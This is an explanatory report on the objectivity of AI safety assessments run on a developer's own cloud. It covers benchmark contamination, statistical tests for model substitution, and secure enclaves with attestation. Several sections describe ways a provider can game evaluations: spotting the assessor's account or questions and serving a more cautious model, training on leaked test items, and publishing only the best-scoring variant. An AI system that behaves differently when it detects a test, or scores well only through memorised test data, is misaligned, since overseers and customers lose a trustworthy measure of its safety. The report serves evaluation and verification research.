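# Can a voluntary AI assessment be objective when the assessed firm owns the cloud it runs on?

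## What happens in an AI assessment, and who are the parties?

An AI assessment examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, against stated criteria and reports the result. Companies undergo assessments to find faults before a release and to reassure customers. Governments and researchers carry them out to learn what a new model can do and how it might cause harm. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count both evaluation and verification as assessment. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation, and verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Many assessments need both. For example, a safety score comes from an evaluation, but it is of little use to a customer unless someone has also verified that the model tested is the one on sale.

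An assessment usually involves a developer, a cloud provider, an assessor, the owner of the test questions, a standards body and a reader who relies on the result. One company can have several of these roles. In 2026, for example, outside assessors tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model on Google's own cloud. Whether such a result can be objective depends on what each party does and could do, so this section follows one assessment from beginning to end.

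### From the choice of questions to the published result

Suppose a company has built a chatbot and hopes to sell it to a bank. The bank wants evidence that the chatbot will not help anyone commit fraud. The company is the developer, and during the test it is also the assessed firm.

Someone first has to decide what counts as a failure. For example, a chatbot may help people by explaining how fraudsters trick them out of their passwords, but not by writing the fraudulent email. Standards bodies, which often have members from industry and research, make these decisions by writing shared definitions and procedures. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that working groups at the industry consortium MLCommons defined the hazards and the criteria for a violation in its safety test, AILuminate.

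AILuminate is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark owner commissions the questions and decides who may see them. Outside suppliers wrote AILuminate's prompts (the inputs to the model) under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them broadly even with its own working groups. MLCommons is therefore both standards body and benchmark owner, a milder combination of roles than Google's.

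The assessor, the person or organisation that carries out the examination and judges the result, needs access to the model. A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers guard the weights of their best models because the weights took an enormous investment to produce and could be dangerous if misused. So the assessor normally sends questions to the developer's servers through an interface and gets answers back. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access and describe it as typical of most outside evaluations today. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data.

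The model runs in a data centre, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing in its own data centres. The largest providers are called hyperscalers. A provider that hosts the model has physical control of the test. Trask and colleagues point out that, in theory, a provider can see all the data on its computers, and can pretend to run one program while running another and sending back false results.

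The assessor then scores the answers. Scoring leaves room for discretion because a small change in a prompt's wording can change the reply, and reasonable people disagree about when a helpful answer becomes harmful. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, advises evaluators to define the range of acceptable results before the test begins.

The assessment ends with a report. An assessor who has seen confidential material typically works under a contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. The bank, as the reader, may receive a single score and a summary, and insurers, investors and officials may rely on the same summary. Because developers change their systems all the time, a conclusion that was accurate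 at first can mislead within days or weeks.

### Why the questions have to stay secret

With interface access, every question reaches the developer's servers in readable form. If the developer stores those questions and they end up in later training data, the next version of the model will have already seen the test questions. Benchmark contamination is a model's exposure to a test's questions, or close variants of them, before the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to a student who sees the exam paper in advance, and whose perfect score no longer measures what the student knows. In a safety test, contamination could do worse than inflate the score, because a model could learn to refuse the exact prompts on the list and still comply with rewordings of them.

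Benchmark data can leak into a model's training data without anyone cheating, and this seems to happen often. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. They also cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination inflates scores, and that the inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. The effect of size is a problem for anyone who assesses the most advanced systems, because they tend to be large.

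Developers have long responded with contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements, under which they promise not to store the assessor's questions. These may well work, but the assessor has to trust the developer to keep its promise, and even an honest developer can leak data by accident. Alternatively, the assessor could take a copy of the weights and run the test on its own machines. Some assessors do receive weights, for instance to study a model's internal activity, but Trask and colleagues say these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. The researchers know of no outside assessor that has ever received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

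The assessor with the best access is thus likely to be the one closest to the company.

### First, second and third parties

In discussions of auditing, assessments are classified by how independent the assessor is of the assessed firm. In a first-party assessment, the company examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the reviewer has a contract with the company. A third-party assessor is more independent. Bogen notes that researchers find the boundary between the second and third kinds ambiguous. This is understandable, since an outside laboratory that signs a confidentiality agreement to get access has, in a sense, become less independent of the company.

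She proposes judging independence by four things rather than by labels: who controls which systems the assessor may examine, who controls the questions, how much of the findings is made public, and whether the assessor hopes for a long relationship with the firm or others like it. By these criteria, some well-known outside work is only modestly independent. METR, a research organisation that has designed and run tests with leading AI developers, has itself cautioned against treating those efforts as meaningful oversight.

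An assessor is independent if it has no ties that could sway its choice of test, its judgement or its report. A conflict of interest is an incentive that could sway a judgement, whether or not it does, so pointing one out is not an accusation of dishonesty. A developer has such an incentive because a good score helps sell its product, and an assessor has one if it wants to be hired again. A benchmark owner may have one too, because few developers may be willing to take a test on which they all score badly.

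Company insiders know the system best and can test it early, when it is easier to change. Outsiders are more credible but often see too little to judge the risk. Still, Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed.

Most of this activity is not legally required. A voluntary protocol is a written procedure that a company chooses to follow for running and reporting an assessment. The safety commitments that AI developers have given the White House are also voluntary. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, records that many public commenters favoured mandatory mechanisms, while others thought voluntary commitments were enough. Among the commenters, a group of advocacy organisations argued that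 schemes built mainly on first- and second-party audits "tend to further empower industry leaders". The agency favoured a mix of internal and independent evaluation, and thought legal requirements might also be necessary.

### Four questions about objectivity

A result is objective to the degree that it does not depend on who gains from it and that someone with no stake can check it. This is different from independence, which is a property of the assessor, and either can exist without the other. An assessor with no ties to anyone will still publish a wrong figure if the questions leaked or a different model answered them, and a company's own engineers can produce a figure that outsiders can reproduce.

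It is useful to break objectivity into four questions:

1. Was the test fair and relevant?
2. Did the stated model really run?
3. Did the assessor judge the result without pressure?
4. Can an outsider check the result and publish what they find?

Fairness covers contamination, but keeping a test secret does not make it a good one. The bank in the example cares about fraud, so secret questions about chemistry would not help it. Bogen warns that without established standards, the choice of measure can be opaque or arbitrary, and that companies can game it.

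Developers keep many versions of a model, so it matters which one is tested. The tested version might have an extra safety filter or special instructions that customers never get, or it might be last month's version, and no one could tell from the score.

Pressure can come from outside, through fees or the promise of future access, and from inside. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams within AI companies to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

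A published result can mislead even when every measurement was made honestly. In 2025, Singh and colleagues, whose research Trask and colleagues cite, found that one leading developer had privately tested 27 variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers, and had then published only the top scorer. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best score would still have been, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. A reader who sees only that score cannot correct for the 26 unpublished ones.

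A strong answer to one of the four questions does not make up for a weak answer to another. Proof that the right model ran is of little use if the developer had already seen the test questions, and a fair test by an honest assessor does not help the public if the developer can suppress the report.

### Which companies combine the roles

A vertically integrated provider owns several layers of AI supply, which in this report means the cloud and the model, and sometimes the chips. Four companies clearly fit this description in late 2026.

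Google develops the Gemini models, runs Google Cloud and designs its own AI chips. Amazon has the largest cloud business, Amazon Web Services, along with its own chips and the Nova family of models. Microsoft runs Azure and for years relied mainly on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft now has advanced models of its own and is free to compete with OpenAI directly. In China, Alibaba owns both Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen models. It has released many Qwen models with open weights, which anyone can download. An assessor can test those models on a machine of its own choosing, which largely removes the problem of relying on the assessed firm's cloud.

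Azure and Google Cloud are large businesses with much to lose. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Azure took in $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

A company that develops the model, owns the data centre and helps to write the standard can affect whether the test is fair and which model runs. If it also decides which assessors get access and has a say over publication, it can affect all four items on the list.

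The position of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is different. Anthropic does not run a public cloud. It buys computing from companies that also invest in it, sell its models and compete with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives the figures from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public:

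| Cloud provider | Anthropic's minimum spending commitment | Economic stake in Anthropic before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion through 2033 | at least 6.6% |
| Amazon | $110 billion through 2036 | roughly 9% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | not given |

Amazon also held notes that it could convert into roughly another 11% of Anthropic, although its holding is capped at 12% unless Amazon waives the cap. IT-Online's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026) reported that technology partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia invested a further $26 billion when Anthropic listed on 19 November. All three cloud companies have therefore invested in Anthropic. The number of firms that both build models and sell computing may also be growing. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models.

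OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, which held about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025 and 24% in September 2026. OpenAI may use other clouds, but at the restructuring it committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, put Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion in one quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

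The cloud owner's incentives in an assessment depend on whose model is being assessed. When Gemini runs on Google Cloud, Google gains only from a good score. When Claude runs on Amazon's machines, Amazon has mixed motives. It gains as a shareholder and reseller if Claude does well, but as the maker of Nova it might gain if Claude does badly. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic also acknowledged that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest".

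If a cloud provider interfered with a test of Claude to Anthropic's disadvantage, Anthropic would have both the motive and the expertise to notice. In a test of Gemini on Google Cloud, Google is both the developer and the cloud provider, so there is no second company to play that role. Anthropic's involvement does not protect against interference that makes Claude look better, and Anthropic might hesitate to quarrel with a supplier because, by its own account, moving its work elsewhere would be costly and slow.

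## What can a cloud owner do to a test of its own model?

Google could influence a test of Gemini on Google Cloud in many ways, but it could do most of the same things if it rented its computers from another company. It has most of these powers because Gemini is closed, meaning outsiders can use the model but cannot download its weights. OpenAI, for example, rents computing from Microsoft and still controls what an assessor sees when connecting to its models. Owning the cloud gives Google further powers and removes a second company that might notice interference.

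In the table, "documented" means that companies have used the power, though not necessarily in bad faith or against an assessor.

| Power | Does any developer of a closed model have it? | What does owning the cloud add? | Documented or possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the questions | Yes, if the assessor uses the developer's interface | Access to questions that the assessor keeps on a machine it rents in that cloud | Routine with interface access |
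| Serving a different version or configuration | Yes | The ability to replace a program that the assessor runs on a rented machine | Documented among companies that host models |
| Recognising the assessor | Yes, from the account or the questions | Billing and network records | Monitoring of users is documented; special treatment of assessors is possible |
| Altering or losing logs | Yes, for its own software | Control of the data centre's records | Possible |
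| Limiting time and capacity | Yes | Control of the machines themselves | Documented |
| Restricting tests or publication by contract | Yes | A second contract, for the cloud service | Documented |

### Seeing the questions

A developer must receive an assessor's questions to answer them. An assessor might try to limit the developer's access by storing the questions on a machine rented in the developer's cloud, but the developer, which owns the machine, could in theory read its memory unless the hardware encrypts it. In either case, the harm depends on whether the questions end up in training data and how much this raises the model's score.

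Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for leaks in 31 open models, using two collections of maths problems. They gave each model the beginning of a problem, in both its original wording and paraphrases, and checked whether it could continue word for word. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably seen it before. About half of the models may have trained on the collections' practice problems, which is acceptable if the developer says so. The evidence of training on the test problems was weaker, although one small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued every sampled snippet in 25 of them. Xu and colleagues stress that their measure does not imply cheating. Trask and colleagues describe the evidence of leakage as strong, which is fair only if leakage includes practice problems.

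Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how training on a test's problems affects scores. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem maths test in the training text. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems.

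In the experiment, a hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. The log of one assessment would be a far smaller share of what a company like Google trains on, so a single accidental leak might not inflate a score much. But I would not rely on this, because the largest model had only 344 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. A developer could also use leaked questions late in training, when a small amount of text may have a larger effect.

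*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, for instance when a company trains one model on another's output. None of this work shows that a developer has trained on an outside assessor's secret questions.

### Serving a different model

A developer could add instructions or filters to the model it gives an assessor, or substitute a smaller or compressed model. Some of these changes are ordinary engineering. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, note that the image generators Dall-E and Gemini had a filter that added words to users' prompts to make the people pictured more diverse. They also credit Google with offering stable, clearly labelled versions of Gemini. But a label helps an assessor only if it is accurate, and the assessor cannot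 check whether it is.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test for changes to a model, which collects answers from the service and from a reference copy and compares them position by position. If two answers from the same source match more often than two answers from different sources, the sources probably differ. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The changes included compression, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money.

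The researchers then examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as if the provider had substituted a different model. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test cannot show why a service differs, and cost-cutting or a software error seems at least as likely as an intent to mislead. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say they did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

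*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to unofficial resellers that claim to provide well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinct from the official model's. According to the paper, a pass would not have certified the service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

A provider that wanted to avoid detection could probably do so. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several detection methods on compressed models:

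- Text classifiers, which look for a model's characteristic style, did no better than a coin toss. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy with the same method when they compared entirely different models.
- The test from Gao and colleagues rarely caught the compression of smaller models. For larger ones it worked better, but when the provider used the compressed version for only a fifth of the answers, the detection rate fell to about the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.
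- Exact comparison failed even without any substitution. Across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

A stronger method uses log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word or part of a word it produced. These are sensitive to small changes in the weights, but the provider decides whether to reveal them. In March 2025, Google's Vertex AI service gave them for the top five candidates at each step, while Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic gave none. Researchers are still improving the tests, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces one for compressed, fine-tuned, jailbroken and fully replaced models. But Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider.

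### How many questions would an assessor need?

Suppose that the true model breaks the safety rules on 4% of prompts, and that the company serves the assessor a more cautious version that breaks them on 2%. The assessor wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard approximation for the number of prompts, n, that each version has to answer is:

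n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.02, this gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per version. The assessor would expect roughly 46 violations from the true model and 23 from the substitute. With 250 prompts per version, it would expect 10 and 5, and would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

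If the company used the cautious version for a random half of the prompts, the violation rate would be 3%, and the assessor would need about 5,300 prompts for each version. That is more than four times as many as if the company used the cautious version for every prompt, because the difference in violation rates would be half as large.

This is far more than the 250 answers in Gao and colleagues' simulations, because a whole answer carries more information than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". But their prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles. A safety filter that acts only on dangerous requests could leave the answers to such prompts unchanged, so an assessor who cares about safety may still have to compare the violation rates.

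A more basic problem is that both methods need a trusted copy of the true model for comparison, which the assessor of a closed model does not normally have. An assessor with such a copy could run the whole assessment on it and ignore the company's interface.

The assessor can partly solve this problem by comparing the version the company provides for the assessment with the one ordinary customers can buy. If the two match, the assessor has some evidence that its results apply to the product. This would not help with a model that is not yet on sale, and it works only if the company cannot tell that the assessor is the one buying access.

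### Recognising the assessor and keeping the records

The company can often recognise an assessor easily because it gave the assessor its account. Cai and colleagues model a provider that looks for familiar test questions, answers them with the genuine model, and gives everyone else a cheaper one. They present this as a possible attack and do not report any real cases. In a safety test, the company would have an incentive to give the assessor the more cautious model. Keeping the questions secret makes a test harder to recognise by its wording, but the company can still recognise the account.

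Companies monitor how people use their models. Harrington and Vermeulen mention that OpenAI and Microsoft detected a hacking group from its queries. A safety researcher trying to get dangerous answers looks much like a malicious user, so an assessor may attract attention even when posing as a customer. A cloud owner could also link an account to payments and to other machines the same customer rents.

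If someone later disputes the result, logs could help settle which version of the model answered. The assessor's own record of questions and answers does not identify the software that produced the answers. A developer that rents its servers controls its own software's logs, but the cloud provider has separate records of the machines. Those records might not identify the model, but they could contradict a false account of when a machine was running or who had access to it. A company that is both developer and cloud provider holds both sets of records and could alter or lose both.

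Logs may also be missing for innocent reasons, or even because the assessor asked for them not to be kept. Zero-logging arrangements can remove the evidence of what happened unless the parties agree to record the model version without the text.

### Limiting time, capacity and permission

Companies normally limit how many questions a customer can send in a given period because computing is expensive and other customers need it. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these limits may prevent an assessor from getting statistically significant results. The example above needs about 2,280 answers to detect one fairly large difference, and an assessor with a few days of access may have dozens of other things to measure.

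A cloud owner can also withhold machines or switch them off. The party that launches an enclave can turn it off, even in the sealed arrangement that Trask and colleagues describe. This is cruder than substitution because the assessor would notice immediately and could complain publicly if its contract allowed.

The clearest evidence of actual interference with outside researchers involves contracts. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Harrington and Vermeulen, report that by 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney closed, without a refund, several paid accounts belonging to researchers studying whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. Such suspensions seem to have been fairly rare, but all the developers in the review banned harmful content, which safety tests often have to try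 to produce.

It is also unclear how US anti-hacking law, which lets companies sue people who gain unauthorised access to a computer, applies to someone who merely persuades a chatbot to break its rules. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised legal protection for good-faith security research, but it was not clear that any of the developers extended this to safety research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that at a workshop that year, the auditing researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

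A company can have these powers over accounts without owning a cloud business, but owning one gives it a second set of terms to enforce. *DeWitt Clause*, an undated post on Google's user forum, quotes terms for Cloud Spanner, a Google database service. Customers could run benchmarks, but could publish the results only with Google's written consent and if they gave Google the information needed to repeat the test. The terms may have changed since, and they concerned a database, not an AI model. Asking for enough detail to repeat a test is reasonable and arguably makes the result more objective, but a consent requirement lets the company block an accurate result that it dislikes.

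An assessor that Google has invited can negotiate around such terms. They matter more to uninvited assessors, who may also be the most independent.

### Hosting the test of a rival's model

A cloud provider has mixed motives when it hosts the assessment of a competitor's model, as Amazon would in a test of Claude. If it wanted a poor result, it could in theory serve a degraded version, slow the test down or provide too little capacity. However well the rival does, the provider might also gain from copying the questions if its own model will later face the same secret test.

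Substitution is easier to detect in this case, because the rival has a trusted copy of its own model. Anthropic could send the same prompts to Claude on Amazon's service and to a copy on machines elsewhere, and compare the answers. Gao and colleagues did something similar with Meta's Llama, whose published weights let anyone make the comparison. Among the companies hosting Llama, Amazon Bedrock was one of the two providers with the most services that failed, while all of Microsoft's passed.

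The Bedrock result is evidence that a large cloud provider can serve a noticeably different version of someone else's model. It is weak evidence of sabotage, because the other provider with the most failures was Perplexity, a much smaller company, and compression to save money could explain both results. Anthropic also cannot use the comparison to detect whether the host has copied an assessor's questions, since copying them would leave the answers unchanged.

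## How can an outsider check what ran on a computer it does not control?

Secure enclaves are meant to stop a cloud provider from copying an assessor's questions or swapping the model unnoticed. An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, and work inside it confidential computing. Early enclaves had room for only a small program, but current ones can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

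### From a secret in the chip to a signed statement

During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor. The chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that anyone can then check with the public key. A valid signature therefore comes from a genuine chip, provided that the secrets have never leaked and the maker has kept its own certification keys secure.

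When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud provider who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

Encryption keeps the owner out, but the program inside could still send the questions to the developer. The assessor therefore needs to know which program is running, so the machine computes hashes of its software. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Changing one character changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware (the basic software that starts a machine) to the application. The chip puts these hashes, which engineers call measurements, into a report and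 signs it to produce the attestation.

A dishonest provider might record a valid attestation from an honest enclave and present it later while running something else. To prevent this, the assessor sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request. The signed report has to contain that number, and an old recording would contain the wrong one.

### What should the hash be?

A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the file that the computer runs. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, for example because the compiler adds the time of day. In a reproducible build, everyone gets an identical file, and so the same hash. The assessor can read the public source code, compile it and compare hashes, or have someone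 it trusts do this. If the company has substituted other software, one honest person can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

The chip's built-in firmware is closed, so the assessor has to trust the chip maker for that layer. Trask and colleagues point out that every user of the chip gets the same firmware, so a cloud provider cannot use it to target one assessor.

The verifier is the party that checks the signature, the nonce and the hashes. An assessor can do this itself, often with open-source tools, or leave it to an online service. These services differ in how much they check. *Move fast, make shit*, an undated personal post by an engineer who works on confidential computing at Google, describes a Microsoft service that confirmed a report was genuine but left customers to check the hashes. A pass from such a service shows that the chip is real, but not what it is running.

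### One question, there and back

Suppose that the assessor of the bank's chatbot wants to ask a secret question about password fraud. The model is on a rented machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the type of chip that does most of the calculation in a large model. The question passes through both chips, so both need protection. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how each chip proves its identity. In outline, the question travels as follows:

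1. The assessor's machine sends a nonce and asks for an attestation.
2. The enclave created its own pair of keys when it started. The Intel hardware produces a report that covers the software hashes, the nonce and the enclave's public key. A small separate enclave signs the report with a key that traces back to Intel.
3. Software in the Intel enclave sends the GPU another nonce, and the GPU signs a report of its own. The verifier compares this report with reference values from NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate.
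4. The assessor compares the hashes with the expected ones. If any of them differ, it sends nothing.
5. The assessor encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it. The provider's network carries the scrambled text.
6. The enclave decrypts the question and passes it to the GPU over a second encrypted connection. The model writes its answer.
7. The answer returns to the assessor in encrypted form. Alternatively, scoring software inside the enclave reads the answer and releases only a score.

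Google released open-source software for encrypted connections of this kind in June 2026, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of another Google system by the security firm NCC Group, noted that an observer could still see when encrypted messages were sent and how long they were.

The protection also slows the model down, though estimates vary a lot. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5%. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% for a small Llama model on a newer NVIDIA chip, with the lower figure when the chip handled many requests at once. Either slowdown would be acceptable for a test with a few thousand questions.

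### Approving code that neither side can fully read

An enclave protects a customer from the cloud provider, but in an assessment two customers also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that compares two numbers and then deletes them. One starts an enclave running this program, both check the attestation, and each sends in a balance.

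This works because both parties can read the program, but in an assessment the code may contain secrets. The developer's code for running the model could reveal how the model works, and the assessor's scoring code could reveal the assessor's method. Even secret code, however, consists largely of small standard operations from public software libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The two parties can agree on a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each party then uploads its code with the secret parts hidden from the other party, and software in the enclave checks that those parts use only operations on the list. The parties read the rest, and the enclave runs the code once both have approved it.

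The assessor can then be fairly confident that the hidden code will not transmit its questions. The approach requires the developer to write its code in this form, which Google did not fully manage in the Gemini pilot. The parties also have to be careful about the output, since a developer that receives the model's full answers may be able to work out the questions.

The list also places no limit on which model the developer uploads, so the developer could still substitute a more cautious one.

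### Tying the score to the model on sale

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the tested model with the one that customers use. An enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement that links these hashes to the score. Customers later send their questions to a second enclave, which hashes the model it has loaded and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. In the example, the bank could check for itself that it was using the model that passed.

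The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU, and ran three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. They compressed a small Llama model to fit the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

According to the paper, running the model in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary CPU (a general-purpose processor) and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. The second figure seems to be an error. By the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU, and 21.7 is the ratio between the CPU and the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to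 perhaps five times. Measurements by Schambach and colleagues suggest the overhead would be even lower.

The developer must also serve the model to customers from an enclave, which is a bigger obstacle. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI does not offer customers enclave attestation for Gemini, and attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Without attestation, customers have no hash of the model they are using to compare with the hash of the tested model.

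### Who would have to collude?

Trask and colleagues openly state their central assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. The provider has the machine but lacks the chip's secrets, and the chip maker, which can certify chips, does not normally have the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how, if the two colluded, the chip maker could help produce valid attestations for a fake enclave, possibly without anyone noticing. This would not necessarily let them read the memory of a genuine enclave that was already running, but an assessor that sent its questions to the fake one would have exposed them.

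Enclaves can also fail without collusion. The same survey describes a processor flaw, the ÆPIC Leak, that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone. Some published attacks on enclave hardware need physical access to the machine, which a cloud owner has. The owner also decides which machine runs which job. As the Google engineer points out in *Move fast, make shit*, someone who had extracted the secrets of one chip could send a chosen customer's work to that chip.

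The assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude is less safe when one of them gains from the result. If Anthropic had Claude tested on Amazon's cloud with AMD processors, three companies with different interests would be involved. If Gemini were tested on Google Cloud with Intel processors, Google and Intel would still have to collude, but Google would have a reason to suggest it. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, note that organisations that pool data in a cloud often regard the provider as neutral and worry mainly about each other. An assessor cannot treat the provider as neutral when it is also the company under assessment.

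Even so, it is hard to see why Intel would agree, since it would risk its reputation with every other customer to give Google a better safety score. A more realistic concern is that the cloud provider may not need the chip maker's help. It may have written some of the software in the enclave, and if it also runs the verifier the assessor relies on, it can approve its own enclave. If it also designed the chip that signs the attestation, no second company is involved.

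### Whose signature does the assessor rely on?

The company that vouches for the chip is the root of trust.

| Hardware | Root of trust | Independent of a cloud owner that tests its own model? | What else the assessor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Intel | Yes | Often, firmware from the cloud provider |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD | Yes | Often, firmware or system software from the cloud provider |
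| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | NVIDIA | Yes | An Intel or AMD enclave for the rest of the machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | Not for Amazon's models | Amazon's hardware and software |
| Google's TPU platform | Google | Not for Google's models | Google's internal authorisation service |

With Intel and AMD, the weak point is the software between the chip and the customer. In March 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues examined whether enclaves on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud required customers to trust only the chip maker, and found that none met that standard. Google's firmware was closed, so customers could compare its hash only with a value from Google. Amazon had published its firmware, and customers could rebuild it, but Amazon's tools altered the customer's operating system before launch, and the attestation did not cover the altered version. The study left out Confidential Space, the Google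 service that later hosted the Gemini pilot, because at the time it used an older AMD technology with weaker protection.

Customers could solve the firmware problem by supplying their own firmware, but the Google engineer reports that Microsoft tried this and found too little demand. The engineer estimates that the necessary changes would cost at least $20 million, plus $1 million a year for maintenance.

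Since June 2026, customers of Confidential Space have been able to use Intel's verification service in place of Google's, so they no longer have to rely on Google to vouch for its own enclave. But according to Intel's documentation, the service compares the hashes with known-good values that Google provides. Intel can therefore confirm that the chip is genuine and that the software is a version Google approved, but not that the approved version is harmless.

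NCC Group tested this arrangement for Google. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, found no major vulnerabilities and concluded that Intel's service, combined with storage on Amazon's cloud, "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google". That conclusion seems too strong, because their list of threats includes an insider who tampers with the reference values, which Google signs.

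*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates NVIDIA's enclaves as currently the most relevant for AI governance because the protection is on the GPU, the chip that runs large models. One possible use it lists is proving that a specific safety evaluation produced a specific result, but it concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators can rely on it.

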